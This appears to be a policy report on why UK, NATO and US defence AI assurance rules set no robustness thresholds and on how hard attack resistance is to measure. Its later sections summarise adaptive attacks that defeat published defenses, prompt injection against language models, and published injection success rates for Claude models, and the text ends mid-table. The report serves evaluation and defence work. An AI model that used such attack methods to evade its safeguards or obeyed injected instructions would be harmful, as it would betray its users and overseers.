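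Outside experts could fill part of the gap. A January 2026 briefing paper from CETaS, a security research center at the Alan Turing Institute, lists supply-side and demand-side challenges to growing the UK's AI assurance market in defense and security.

In early 2026, the ministry's Defence AI Centre published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* for project teams, with templates, checklists and a map of the evidence they should gather. As the lawyer Tom Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence*, the templates include "model cards", short documents that record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and "system cards", which do a similar job for the whole system. Assurance is meant to continue throughout a system's life, with repeated reviews.

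A model card would be a good place to record that the detector found 62% of trucks under a certain net, along with what the attacker knew, so that anyone considering reusing the detector could see the figure. But recording the figure would not settle whether it is good enough, and Whittaker describes no minimum scores in the handbook.

The ministry also recommends a set of AI ethics playing cards to help development teams discuss its principles. The question on one card, *Measuring Robustness*, is how to decide whether a system is "suitably" robust. The principle quoted there calls for performance within "acceptable performance parameters", so the team has to work out what is acceptable.

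*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), a review of the directive's requirements by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, examines these difficulties more systematically. It identifies eight areas of difficulty, starting with the adequacy of evidence and argument. According to PulseAugur's automated summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, the review concludes that the directive is a foundation for governance but needs better methods, guidance and organizational capabilities. A lack of methods for judging evidence is a serious problem because the directive leaves risk owners to decide whether the evidence is adequate.

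### The AI Model Arena

The AI Model Arena, a platform that runs the same tests on all the models suppliers submit, is the most concrete British attempt to measure these qualities. The Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced it in November 2025, and *AI in defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says it went live in March 2026. The platform can assess up to 100 models at once and scores them on performance, reliability, robustness and security, drawing on requirements such as those in JSP 936.

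Advai, which built the platform, says in *The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025) that it works with the customer to design tests for each use. "Reliability" means that a model behaves consistently in normal conditions, "robustness" that it does so in edge conditions, and "security" that it does so under adversarial conditions. Adversarial robustness is therefore covered by the security score.

Consistency alone would be a poor measure of security. A detector that finds half of all trucks, whether or not they are under a net, is perfectly consistent but not very useful. The separate performance score might show this, but a buyer would want to see how many netted trucks each detector finds.

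The results appear on leaderboards, and neither the ministry nor Advai mentions a pass mark in these announcements. The ministry uses the scores to choose which suppliers go forward. If six detectors enter and the best finds 55% of painted trucks, it leads the table for painted trucks but may still be much too weak to use in war. The effective cutoff is the score of the lowest-scoring supplier admitted, which depends on which other suppliers entered.

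A current competition closely resembles the vehicle detector example. In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* invited suppliers to compete to provide object detection for autonomous drones that operate over land in a swarm. The first stage runs from September 16 to October 11. In the second, from October 14 to 30, suppliers work more closely with military users on increasingly representative data. Those selected for a third stage continue in early 2027.

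The public summary of the competition gives no pass mark, but it lists a September 9 session where suppliers would get more detail on the first dataset and the evaluation. The material for bidders could therefore include a minimum score. Such a score would be a condition for staying in the competition, but not necessarily for putting the drones into service. The Ministry of Defence describes the platform as a step before more comprehensive testing.

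The Arena is some evidence against a strong version of the immaturity explanation, because the ministry trusts measurements of behavior under adversarial conditions enough to let them influence which companies it works with. But ranking detectors is easier than setting a threshold for them. If the nets in the test are slightly thinner than real ones, every detector's score rises, but the order may stay the same. A threshold of 80% would then be misleading, because detectors that pass the test might fail with real nets.

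Identical tests may also leave out adaptive attacks, which an enemy designs with knowledge of a particular detector. If every model faces the same fixed set of altered images, the leaderboard treats suppliers equally but may overstate how robust all their models are. The Arena could avoid this by giving each attacker the same time and access instead of the same images.

Scores also go out of date as people use a system in new ways. Hogan Lovells gives the fictional example of a tool for sorting sensor data. Analysts first use it well away from live operations, but its output gradually becomes one of the inputs to decisions about where to send drones. An evaluation before deployment could not settle whether the tool suits that later use. The directive partly covers this by requiring users to monitor performance and projects to define the operating context, but somebody would have to notice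 that the old target no longer fits.

### NATO's principles and the role of national buyers

In October 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. Under the reliability principle, each AI application should have an explicit, well-defined use. Its safety, security and robustness should be tested and assured for that use throughout its life, including through NATO or national certification procedures. The principle requires a process, much as national policies do, and sets no passing score.

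NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, and the public summary includes the goal of an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. Shared test facilities would help smaller members that can't afford their own red teams. They would also make results easier to compare, but they would not determine how well a detector has to perform.

A NATO certification standard could set a robustness threshold. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence reported that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, and that the results would inform Part 2 of JSP 936 and future versions of Part 1. Assessors need criteria to certify a system, and a robustness threshold would be a natural one. But the criteria could just as well be about process, such as whether the developer analyzed threats and kept records.

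NATO's decisions will affect most systems through national procurement. The alliance owns some equipment, including a fleet of surveillance aircraft, but member countries own most of the forces and sign most of the contracts. A NATO threshold for vehicle detectors would apply to a British drone only if the ministry adopted it in policy, or the project wrote it into the drone's requirements and then the contract. NATO's reliability principle also allows for national certification.

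The British directive takes the same approach to AI shared by allies. Under paragraph 113, before the UK uses a foreign system, the relevant senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy and must have a statement of ethical assurance. An ally's figure for detection "under attack" would be of limited help without the threat model used in the test. NATO could make such figures comparable without imposing a threshold if its members agreed on a few standard attacks and on how to report the results.

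## Who sets the numbers in a weapons program

The simplest explanation for the missing numbers is that department policy prescribes activities and each program sets its own thresholds. The system is supposed to work this way, and this is a good reason not to have one passing score for all military AI. But it doesn't explain why policy allows a program to set no score at all. Outsiders can't easily check whether programs set one, because few of their requirements, test plans and contracts are public.

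*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025), written by staff of the Pentagon's AI office as a proposal rather than policy, describes a process in which developers make claims about a system, gather evidence for them, and ask the system's stakeholders to accept the case. The top claim is always that the system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks". Developers set the criteria for acceptance. Although the paper calls for rigorous red-teaming against deceptive inputs and poisoned data, it prescribes no acceptable level of performance or risk and directs developers to ask their own organizations for one.

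### Why one number would not fit every system

Suppose policy required every military AI system to be right 80% of the time under attack.

A logistics tool forecasts when engines will need repair. An enemy would have to tamper with maintenance records to mislead it, and mechanics would probably catch many of the bad forecasts when they inspected the engines. A threshold of 80% might be enough for this tool. But a forecast is rarely just right or wrong, so it would be more useful to measure how much worse the forecasts get after an attacker alters, say, 1% of the records.

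A missile seeker has to pick out a ship among decoys. If each missile picks the ship 80% of the time and the missiles fail independently, firing two gives a 96% chance that at least one succeeds. But two copies of the same model will tend to pick the same decoy, and in the worst case the second missile adds nothing. The program would need a number for the pair as well as for the single missile.

A missile-defense classifier separates warheads from decoys. If it recognizes each warhead 80% of the time and ten arrive, the chance that it recognizes all ten is only about 11%, assuming its errors are independent. At 99% per warhead, the chance rises to about 90%. The designers could raise the recognition rate by having the classifier label nearly everything a warhead, but then the defenders would run out of interceptors. So this program needs a recognition rate much higher than 80%, plus a limit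 on false alarms.

An 80% rule would therefore be far too lax for missile defense and in the wrong units for the repair tool. Among outside critics, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that even well-intentioned policies will fall short unless they account for the different ways militaries use AI models.

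Variety among programs doesn't justify leaving out robustness thresholds, because the Pentagon could require every program to set its own threshold and state it for a named attack. The British directive already does something similar for performance in general.

Guidance could also set minimum requirements that vary with risk, rather than one number for every system or none at all. CSIS recommends that Britain's Defence AI Centre publish minimum assurance thresholds for each of the Ministry of Defence's five risk levels. These would define how much assurance is adequate at each level, not what detection rate a system must reach. A similar scheme could require testing a missile seeker against a stronger attacker, and with higher statistical confidence, than a repair tool, while letting each program set its own detection rate.

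### Tailoring and the acquisition pathways

Lugo and Davis (2026) explain in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* that the Department of Defense has organized acquisition into six pathways since 2020. These include separate pathways for major weapons, urgent needs and software, and a "middle tier" for rapid prototyping and fielding. Each pathway has its own documents and reviews, which program offices can adjust to suit the system, a practice officials call tailoring.

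The choice of pathway affects where a robustness threshold could go. A major weapons program has a capability document with key performance parameters. The software pathway replaces these fixed requirements with a looser approach based on users' needs, and a test strategy describes how the program will test each feature. Suppose the army buys the drone as a major weapon and the vehicle detector as software. The drone's requirements might specify only video with the vehicles marked, while the detector's developers work through a list of features users want. Each team could reasonably believe that the other was responsible for performance against nets.

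The middle tier raises a different worry, because it lets the services skip some traditional steps. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, interviewed the "action officers" who follow individual programs for the Pentagon's operational test office. They were concerned that the services could use the middle tier to avoid certain operational and live fire testing requirements (GAO, 2026), though they described this as a possibility rather than a known case. The rule that requires attacks on AI is a live fire rule, so a program that avoided live fire testing could go without the attacks as well as the threshold. As of February 2026, the test office was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

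Testers can ask for a detection rate against nets if they join before the contract is signed, but after that they may only be able to report the rate the detector achieves. In December 2025, GAO reported that test policies for major weapons and middle-tier programs, which account for most of the department's weapons spending, largely failed to reflect good practices such as involving testers early. The policies for software and urgent needs came somewhat closer.

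### Advice for people who write requirements

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on testing AI includes a chapter on requirements and contracts. The chapter starts from the principle that using AI is a design choice and should not itself be a requirement. A drone, for example, should be required to find vehicles, and the contractor should decide whether to use a neural network.

This principle allows a robustness threshold. For example, a requirement to find 80% of vehicles under a particular net can apply to either a detector or a soldier watching the video. But officers who don't know whether the contractor will use AI have less reason to think about poisoned training data or paint patterns designed to fool a neural network.

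The guidebook lists the key performance parameters that were mandatory at the time. The closest to adversarial robustness was system survivability, which covers physical attack, cyberattack and electromagnetic attack. The department expected AI to add vulnerabilities here "primarily in the cyber domain", which would include an enemy breaking into the drone's network. An enemy who paints a truck to evade the drone doesn't damage it, so the drone survives but fails at its job. A threshold for evasion would therefore have to be among the drone-specific requirements, which the program writes itself.

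The department also warns that a requirement has to be testable in practice as well as in principle. Because AI systems are sensitive to small changes, testers may need many trials. If the drone must cope with five kinds of disguise in four kinds of terrain, by day and by night, there are 40 combinations. Testing each one with 100 trucks would mean hiding a truck 4,000 times. A program that can't run that many trials could test only the few combinations that matter most, or it could set no number at all.

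The British Ministry of Defence suggests showing that an AI system is at least equivalent to the approach it replaces, but the American guidebook warns that requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans" are ambiguous. If individual soldiers find between 60% and 85% of netted trucks, the requirement could mean matching the worst soldier, the average or the best, an ambiguity that a fixed percentage avoids.

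Another piece of advice could weaken a threshold that a program has already set. The department expects that, once testers understand an AI system better, programs will be able to accept a shortfall on one measure in exchange for better results on another, as long as the mission still succeeds. Suppose the drone must find 90% of trucks in the open and 80% under nets, and the detector finds 97% and 74%. The program manager might propose accepting this as a fair trade. It might be fair if the weakness were in bad weather, but an enemy who learns about this weakness will use nets.

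The guidebook's advice on contracts is mostly about getting information from the company. It recommends negotiating for access to training data, including synthetic data that the company may regard as a trade secret. It also recommends instruments that show whether the system made a decision for the right reasons. That information would be useful for attack testing. If the detector is recognizing tire tracks rather than trucks, an enemy could defeat it by sweeping the tracks away, and testers would not discover this weakness from its score on ordinary trucks.

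The department suggests asking companies for bids at several levels of data sharing, so that the government can see what each level costs. It doesn't suggest the same for robustness, although the program could learn what each step costs by asking for bids at 70%, 80% and 90% under a named net.

Developers normally want test data that resembles what the system will encounter in the field, but many military systems have to work in very rare events. The department warns in the guidebook that representative data may be counterproductive in such cases. Peacetime footage contains few trucks that anyone is trying to hide, so a detector could do very well on it and still be useless in a war.

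### A trial run on paper

Lugo and Davis took an invented program through the planning phase of the software pathway and checked at each step whether the rules and guidance gave the program office enough direction. The program, called Targeting AI, combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

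They rated the guidance on five topics as explicit, partial or absent. The guidance for Targeting AI was explicit only on testing. It was partial on data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, management after fielding, and human oversight. For the flight planner, the existing rules were generally sufficient.

The good rating for testing means that the guidance directly helps programs define acceptable performance, but the guidance doesn't define what is acceptable. The rating also depends on supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. The core rules for the software pathway are less specific about how to judge a system whose results vary with conditions, and a program office that overlooks the supplement may fall back on simple pass-or-fail software tests.

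The weaker ratings also matter for attacks. Lugo and Davis found no clear requirement for a record linking each release to the exact data, model weights and software behind it. If Targeting AI began to choose the wrong targets, the office might be unable to tell a poisoned dataset from an ordinary software exploit. They also found no standard criteria for when falling performance should trigger retraining. If nobody had to retest the detector, a threshold it met in March would be of little use in September.

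They conclude that a knowledgeable program office can fill these gaps by tailoring, but "the government must already know to ask". An office without that knowledge is likely to rely on the contractor's methods or whatever local expertise it has. A company that chooses both the attack and the passing score for its own detector has an incentive to choose an easy attack.

Lugo and Davis studied an imaginary program, and one analyst with experience in defense acquisition made all the ratings, so another analyst might have rated some topics differently. They looked only at planning documents, not at actual contracts. They show that the rules allow a program to omit a threshold, but not how often programs do so.

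### How much of the evidence is public

The best test of the flexibility explanation would be to review the files of, say, 20 AI programs and count how many set a threshold for performance under attack. If most did, the lack of a threshold in policy would matter much less.

Lugo and Davis leave comparing the rules with real programs, contracts and solicitations to future work. Neither they nor Kapusta and colleagues quote a robustness threshold from an actual program, but neither team set out to find one, so this doesn't show that no program has one.

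This comparison is difficult because capability documents and test plans usually stay inside the government. Solicitations are more open, but the public notice may omit the technical requirements. In the British competition for drone object detection, for example, suppliers were to get details of the evaluation at a separate session.

The operational test office's unclassified annual reports used to be a better source because they described the problems its staff had found in major weapons. By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all of them from its public website, according to a letter to the defense secretary released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI tools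 to build detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities from the reports.

Warren and her co-author, Representative Donald Norcross, criticize the department's changes to the test office. But they quote a law that is hard to get around, which requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, with no distribution controls. The old reports were public for years, so copies presumably survive elsewhere. New ones may be harder to get, while more AI systems are reaching operational testing.

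The public evidence is indirect and mixed. The rules clearly call for programs to set performance requirements, which supports the explanation. But the department's test office complains that requirements for autonomous systems are often untestable or poorly defined, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that current certification procedures leave metrics for AI largely unclear. Robustness thresholds may still exist in program files, but these problems make it risky to assume so.

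### When no program sets a number

If neither policy nor the program sets a threshold, the official who receives the testers' findings has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. This can work well. A threshold written five years earlier might specify a net the enemy no longer uses, while an experienced tester would know what the enemy uses now. A developer can also train a detector to pass one particular test, but it is harder to game the judgment of someone independent who knows the subject.

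The weakness is that everything depends on that person. If a requirement sets a detection rate of 80%, the testers have to measure it, and a result of 55% is a documented failure. Without a requirement, the problem is recorded only if someone thinks to look for it, tests it properly and writes it up. The case for leaving thresholds out of policy therefore depends heavily on the people who review the tests, and the Pentagon has recently cut the number of reviewers.

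### Cuts at the operational test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilian positions and allowed it to keep 15 service members. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the order by citing an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions".

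Reports of the cut's size differ because they count different things. The office had 94 people when the order came, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), so a staff of 45 would be a cut of about 52%. GAO instead counted 126 authorized civilian positions, some of them presumably vacant, and going from 126 to the 30 civilians in the order is a cut of 76%. Military Times describes a partial recovery to 45 positions by September 2025, but that may be the planned size, since the order's 30 civilians and 15 service members also add up to 45.

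The number of programs on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and others because the office decided that they no longer needed oversight. Even so, the workload rose. There were about two programs per authorized civilian position before the cuts and nearly six afterwards. (This is a crude measure, because not everyone in the office follows programs.)

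Action officers told GAO that they had to cover more programs, often in fields they didn't know well, and pointed to gaps especially in electronic warfare. The order also ended contractor support, which cut off access to a central store of test data for about two months. GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify a case where this had happened.

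The services still conduct the tests themselves, and former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety. This seems more reassuring for a truck engine than for an AI system under attack. An engine failure is hard to miss in a service's own test, but a detector that beats a badly chosen net looks like a success, and a second opinion may be the only way to find the problem.

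Congress has pushed back in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. As of June 2026, the office was still analyzing its staffing and workload.

### Requirements and acquisition reform

The joint requirements process ended at the same time as the cuts, so programs and services have even more freedom to decide whether to set a robustness threshold. The guidebook is also now out of date, because its list of mandatory parameters comes from the manual for the old process. A service could still choose to keep the survivability parameter and extend it to attacks on AI.

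In November 2025, Hegseth announced a broader overhaul, according to Military Times. "Portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the program executive officers who had supervised groups of programs. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. Fielding a drone sooner can reduce operational risk, since troops who wait three extra years for it have to look for trucks without it. But if an enemy can hide trucks from the drone's detector with a cheap net, fielding it early moves the risk from the acquisition office to the troops.

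A threshold doesn't have to slow a program down. Kapusta and colleagues expect their process to speed up fielding mainly through clear and consistent requirements, because developers would know in advance what evidence they need. Without a threshold, the detector's developers might spend months arguing over whether 74% is good enough.

Britain divides the work between policy and projects in a similar way, and is also trying to buy faster. Since April 2026, software and AI have gone through a three-month fast-track process. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. But CSIS notes that Britain still has no separate pathway for AI, and that the ministry's rules on monitoring AI after delivery haven't yet become contract terms.

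Three months is a short time for a project team to choose an attack, work out a sensible detection rate and write both into a contract. Published minimums would give the team a starting point. CSIS also recommends that contracts specify in advance what would trigger a decision to retrain a model, and who would make that decision. For the detector, the trigger could be a detection rate below 75% against a standard net in two consecutive monthly checks. The project would have to choose an attack and a number to write that clause.

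## Why attack resistance is hard to measure

A program that wants to set a robustness threshold needs a number that testers can check. Defense guidance may lack thresholds partly because such numbers are hard to produce. No test can currently show that a detector will withstand every attack an enemy might devise, so a general requirement to be "robust" would be untestable. But testers can measure how a detector performs against a specified attack, and at least one AI company already publishes figures of this kind for its language models.

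In *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020) set out the plans of a working group on adversarial AI from across the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. They wrote that researchers had not yet sufficiently investigated how to evaluate the security of AI models, and that quantifying the risk statistically would require a uniform attack budget, such as a fixed percentage of the training data for the attacker to corrupt. Attacks have improved since then, and so have evaluation tools, partly through GARD, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that produced software for evaluating defenses.

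### Accuracy under attack

Most of the research is on image classifiers, which give each image a single label such as "truck" or "car". Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker can change each image by up to a stated amount. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a photograph of a truck with one of an empty field, and every classifier would score zero.

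To a computer, a color image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. They often limit the largest change to any one of these numbers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, mostly used a limit of 0.031, which is 8 steps on a scale of 256 and too small for people to notice. For a limit of size ε, the definition is:

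A(ε) = the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly after every possible change of size ε or smaller

Testers cannot measure A(ε) directly because it depends on every change an attacker could make within the limit ε. Even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and an attacker can change them in more combinations than anyone could try. Testers instead run an attack, which is a program that searches for a harmful change, and count the images for which it finds none. A better search might find changes that this one missed, so the measured score is an upper bound on A(ε), and the true value can be lower but not higher.

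Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 truck photographs correctly before any attack. One attack program fools it on 250 of those, which leaves a score of 70%. A month later, another team's program fools it on 400 more, and the score falls to 30%. The classifier didn't change between the two tests, so its accuracy under attack was never above 30%, even when the measured score was 70%.

This limits what testers can conclude from a test. If the requirement is 80% and the classifier scores 30%, it has failed, whatever attacks come later. If it scores 85%, testers can conclude only that this attack wasn't good enough to make it fail. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because an attacker needs only one that does.

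Testers can catch some bad measurements by checking for the signs Athalye and colleagues list that an attack isn't working properly. For example, if a classifier still gets some images right after the tester removes the limit on how much the attack can change them, the attack must be faulty, because unlimited changes can fool any classifier. A test report that skipped this check would deserve little trust. But an attack can pass all the checks and still be weaker than the enemy's.

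### The record of published defenses

Published defenses have done badly against adaptive attacks, the kind that target one particular defense. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference in 2018, whose designers claimed that they worked even if the attacker had full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on disrupting the calculations that attack programs use. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, and four of the seven ended up with an accuracy of 0%. (For some of them, this figure leaves out an extra kind of training that the designers had combined with the defense.)

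One of the other two defenses trains the classifier on attacked images. It kept 47% accuracy under the new attacks, which did not contradict its designers' claims. So some measurements hold up when outsiders try to break them, although 47% is low compared with the about 95% accuracy of an ordinary classifier on unaltered images.

By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defenses were testing them against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018, but this didn't help much. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen recent defenses and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Most added no robustness. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The designers of twelve of the defenses acknowledged that the new attacks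 worked, and the designers of the other didn't reply.

The same thing then happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on twelve defenses. Some aim to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a drone crew's report, and others aim to stop users from getting harmful content out of the model. The designers of most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one defense, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Even against the most resistant of the four filters tested, the attack succeeded 71% of the time.

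They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected subset of the scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded every time. A military test that used only automated tools could therefore greatly overestimate a language model's resistance to attack.

These counts aren't failure rates for defenses in general. Tramèr and colleagues picked defenses to illustrate different strategies, and Nicholas Carlini is an author of all three papers, so the results don't come from three independent teams. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense worked rather than how much effort it took to beat. A military program would care about that effort, because a defense may be well worth having if hiding a truck takes a team of experts several months.

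Researchers were still finding the same problem in 2026. According to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), standard attack tools badly overestimate the robustness of one family of image defenses, because the tools are designed to produce a result that these defenses make harmless. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which covers defenses that protect training data, simple changes to the attacks recovered substantially more private information from most of the defenses. The same reconstructed images could also get sharply different privacy scores under a different scoring method.

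### Standard attacks and scoring errors

One response is to test every model with the same attacks. AutoAttack, a fixed set of attack programs, is now the standard tool for the main public robustness benchmark, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, variety of attacks and automatic checks that each attack has run for long enough. These features make scores comparable, which a contract needs.

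Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses they tested. A program therefore has to choose between two imperfect tests. A standard attack gives a repeatable score, but that score may be far too high. An expert team gives a more realistic score, but a different team might not get the same one, and the contractor could reasonably object to that.

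AI may change this. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can break image defenses on their own, which is still hard for expert researchers. If agents become good at it, it could become practical for testers to run an adaptive attack on every new version of the vehicle detector. The enemy could use such agents too, so testers would have to repeat any measurement they made before the agents existed.

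Scoring mistakes also make attack resistance hard to measure. Testers of a vehicle detector know where the trucks are, but testers of a language model often use another AI model to judge whether an attack worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that the success rates of several attacks fell significantly after correction for failed attacks that the judge had counted as successful. In one comparison, the attack that had seemed most effective was actually the least effective. Scoring mistakes can therefore make a system look less robust than it is, as well as more robust. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem by checking all their successful attacks by hand, which is slow but seems sensible for a test that could decide a contract.

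### Random trials and chosen attacks

Engineers often use random trials to put an upper limit on a failure rate. If a detector gets through 300 random trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 1%, because a detector that failed 1% of the time would get through all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). This method works well for fog or dust, which occur regardless of the detector's weaknesses.

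A low failure rate on random tests is almost no evidence of how well a detector will resist an opponent. Suppose one paint pattern in 100,000 hides a truck from the detector. Testers who try 300 random patterns have a 99.7% chance of missing every harmful one, and they will correctly report a failure rate below 1%. But an enemy who finds a single harmful pattern, perhaps by practicing on a stolen copy of the detector, could paint it on every truck and raise the failure rate in battle to close to 100%.

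Likewise, the 95% confidence in an attack test applies to other trucks under the same net in similar conditions, but not to other nets.

Averages can also hide weak points. Shipp and colleagues noted that some classes of object are more vulnerable than others, so a detector under attack could find 85% of all vehicles and still miss most of the fuel trucks. They added that in some fields, such as cyber defense, a single catastrophic failure might matter more than a percentage.

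### What certification can guarantee

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a stated size will alter the output. It can sometimes provide a lower bound on accuracy under attack, which testing can't. In the earlier example, the strongest attack so far left the classifier with 30% accuracy. If 12% of the images are both correctly labeled and certified, no attack within the size limit can push accuracy below 12%. Accuracy under the strongest possible attack within that limit is then between 12% and 30%.

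The best-known method for large models is randomized smoothing, which works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise has a standard deviation of σ.
2. Have the classifier label every copy, and take the most common label as the answer.
3. Estimate p, the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. To be safe, use the low end of the estimate.
4. Calculate the radius of the guarantee, which is σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

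Φ⁻¹ comes from the bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of the curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The method works because a small change to the original image barely shifts the collection of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. Random sampling is enough because the defender chooses the noise.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64, and no change smaller than this can alter the answer.

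A coat of paint can change an image by far more than 0.64. Suppose a truck crew paints a square on the roof that covers 50 by 50 pixels in the image and shifts every number in it by 0.5, half the intensity range. The square contains 7,500 numbers, so the change is √(7,500 × 0.5²), or about 43, nearly 70 times the radius. Even a single pixel painted this way would fall outside the guarantee, because it is a change of about 0.87.

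Adding more noise increases the radius, but not by enough. If p stayed at 0.9, σ would have to be about 34 to cover the painted square. That noise would be 34 times the full range from black to white, and no classifier could recognize a truck through it.

Other kinds of certificate suit painted squares better. The National Academies committee cited methods that guarantee an image classifier's answer will stay the same whatever changes within one patch of limited size, and newer versions lose less accuracy and speed. But if the drone flies at half the height, the 50-pixel square becomes 100 pixels wide and may exceed the limit. A net over the whole truck would probably exceed it too. The committee considered certification a promising research area, but found that the methods that work apply only to rather restrictive cases, tend to lower performance and often need huge amounts of computation.

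A certificate can also be misleading. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that makes changes larger than the certified limit but still invisible to people, and causes the defense to certify the wrong label. The mathematics is still correct because the guarantee never covered changes that large, but an operator who saw "certified" next to a label would probably trust it.

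### From images to trucks and missions

Most research on attacks against image models uses digital attacks, in which the attacker edits the image file directly. The truck crew has to use paint, and the camera films the truck from changing angles and in changing light. If each pixel covers 5 cm of ground, a truck 2.5 meters wide is 50 pixels across, and painted details much smaller than 5 cm blur away. An attack that depends on precise changes to individual pixels might well fail.

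On the other hand, digital tests usually require the change to be small, while the crew can use paint as bright as it likes. A person would notice an orange square on the roof, but the square would still work if it stopped the detector from marking the truck and the operator looked only at what the detector marked. A digital score can therefore understate or overstate how well the detector resists attacks on real trucks, and testers can't know which without painting some.

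The National Academies committee recommended separate red-team research on enemies who have not broken into any network and rely on camouflage, concealment and denial, and on enemies who try to break in and then use a range of attacks on the AI. This distinction is useful for setting a threshold because a detector might do well against camouflage but very badly against someone who has its weights.

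A detector's frame-level score also doesn't determine how often the mission succeeds. Suppose a paint pattern cuts the detector's success to 20% of video frames, and the drone films each truck for 30 frames. If detections were independent from frame to frame, the detector would mark the truck at least once in 99.9% of passes. But frames a fraction of a second apart look much the same, so in the worst case the detector marks the truck in every frame on 20% of passes and in no frames on the rest. The mission success rate could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 99.9% for the same frame-level score.

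Operators add more uncertainty, because those who have come to rely on the detector might not look for the trucks it misses. In 2023, the National Academies committee found that the effect of attacks on humans and AI working together was not well understood.

The committee also found that performance often falls as robustness to attack improves, and that researchers didn't understand this trade-off even on benchmark data. Someone who raises the threshold for painted trucks from 60% to 80% may not know whether the detector's performance on ordinary trucks will fall by one percentage point or ten. The committee recommended that the air force fund research to measure the trade-off, including under operational conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning lists trade-offs, theoretical limits on robustness and the difficulty of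 evaluation among the field's key challenges.

### The numbers developers already publish

Despite these serious problems, AI developers have published measurements of attack resistance. The best examples are for prompt injection against language models, which the Pentagon's AI test manual doesn't yet cover.

For its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used an adaptive attack tool from the security company Gray Swan to attack models doing coding tasks. When Opus 4.5 used extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 0.3% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 10.0% of the time. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17.7% and 70.0%.

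Other results come from press reports and commentary on the company's system cards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks. VentureBeat covers Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, including tasks where the model operates a graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a newer benchmark.

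| Model and test | Success with one attempt | Success with many attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
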